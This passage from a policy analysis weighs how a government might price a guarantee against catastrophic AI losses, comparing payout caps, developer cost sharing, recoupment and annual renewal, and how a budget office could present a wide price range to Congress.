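| Terms | Most the government can lose | Yearly price |
|---|---|---|
| Original guarantee | $200 billion | $0.2 billion to $16 billion |
| Payout limit of $100 billion | $100 billion | $0.1 billion to $8 billion |
| Developers also bear 20% | $80 billion | $0.08 billion to $6.4 billion |
| Government also recoups half, after interest | $40 billion | $0.04 billion to $3.2 billion |

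The gap between the highest and lowest price falls from $15.8 billion to about $3.2 billion a year, but the highest is still 80 times the lowest. These terms reduce the amount at stake but add no information about the probability.

The payout limit helps most, because it also removes the need to estimate how bad the worst catastrophe could be. Without a limit, the price would depend on the chance of losses of $2 trillion or $20 trillion, which neither scenarios nor surveys can establish. But a limit helps only if Congress keeps to it, and Congress has paid for losses outside a guarantee before, as it did with pensions.

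Cost sharing saves less money but may lower the probability of a loss, since developers would lose $20 billion of their own in the worst case. It works only if they can pay, so the government could require them to hold the money in advance. Otherwise, taxpayers might have to cover the developers' share.

FDD favors recoupment because premiums are hard to set accurately without claims data, at least in a program's first years. After an event, the government knows what it has paid and can charge that amount. But it can't know in advance whether the industry will be able to pay after a catastrophe. Recouping $40 billion over 20 years at 4 percent interest would take about $2.9 billion a year. The terrorism program can spread such a charge over most commercial insurance policies in the country, whereas an AI program might depend on a few developers whose revenue had collapsed. If recoupment failed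 completely, the highest price in the last row would return to $6.4 billion. Recoupment would also be most likely to fail after the worst disasters, when the government had paid the most.

A short contract would also help. If the government renewed the guarantee each year, it could change the price or terms to reflect new test results. A ten-year guarantee would commit it to an estimate that might be out of date within months.

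### Publishing a range or charging nothing

Leaving the guarantee's cost at zero is also an estimate, and it is lower than every price in the range. A budget office might still do this because the range spans a factor of 80 and any other figure could seem misleading. Zero is also what developers would pay under a guarantee that relied only on recoupment, until a catastrophe happened.

The lowest price in the range is the easiest to defend as a charge. For the original guarantee, it is $200 million a year, or $40 million for each of five developers. Charging $200 million is closer to the right price than charging nothing, wherever in the range the right price falls. A charge of $1 billion would be further off than charging nothing if the right price were below $500 million.

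People could mistake a low charge for an estimate of the risk. Developers would have good reason to quote it, and Congress might expand a program that seemed to pay for itself. The budget office would therefore have to publish the top of the range and the maximum payout next to the charge. It should also publish the spread of the experts' answers, because one expert out of nine can account for most of the average.

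Congress could make some decisions even with a wide range of prices. If it thought the guarantee was worth $20 billion a year to the public, it could approve it at any price in the table, and if it thought the benefit was $100 million, it could reject it at any price. Between those values, the decision depends on the probability of a catastrophe, and the budget office could calculate the highest probability at which a given premium would cover the cost. With a loss multiple of 2, a premium of $1 billion a year covers the $200 billion guarantee only if the chance of a catastrophe is at most 0.25 percent a year, or one in 400. Legislators who think a catastrophe is more likely than that would know they were voting for a subsidy.
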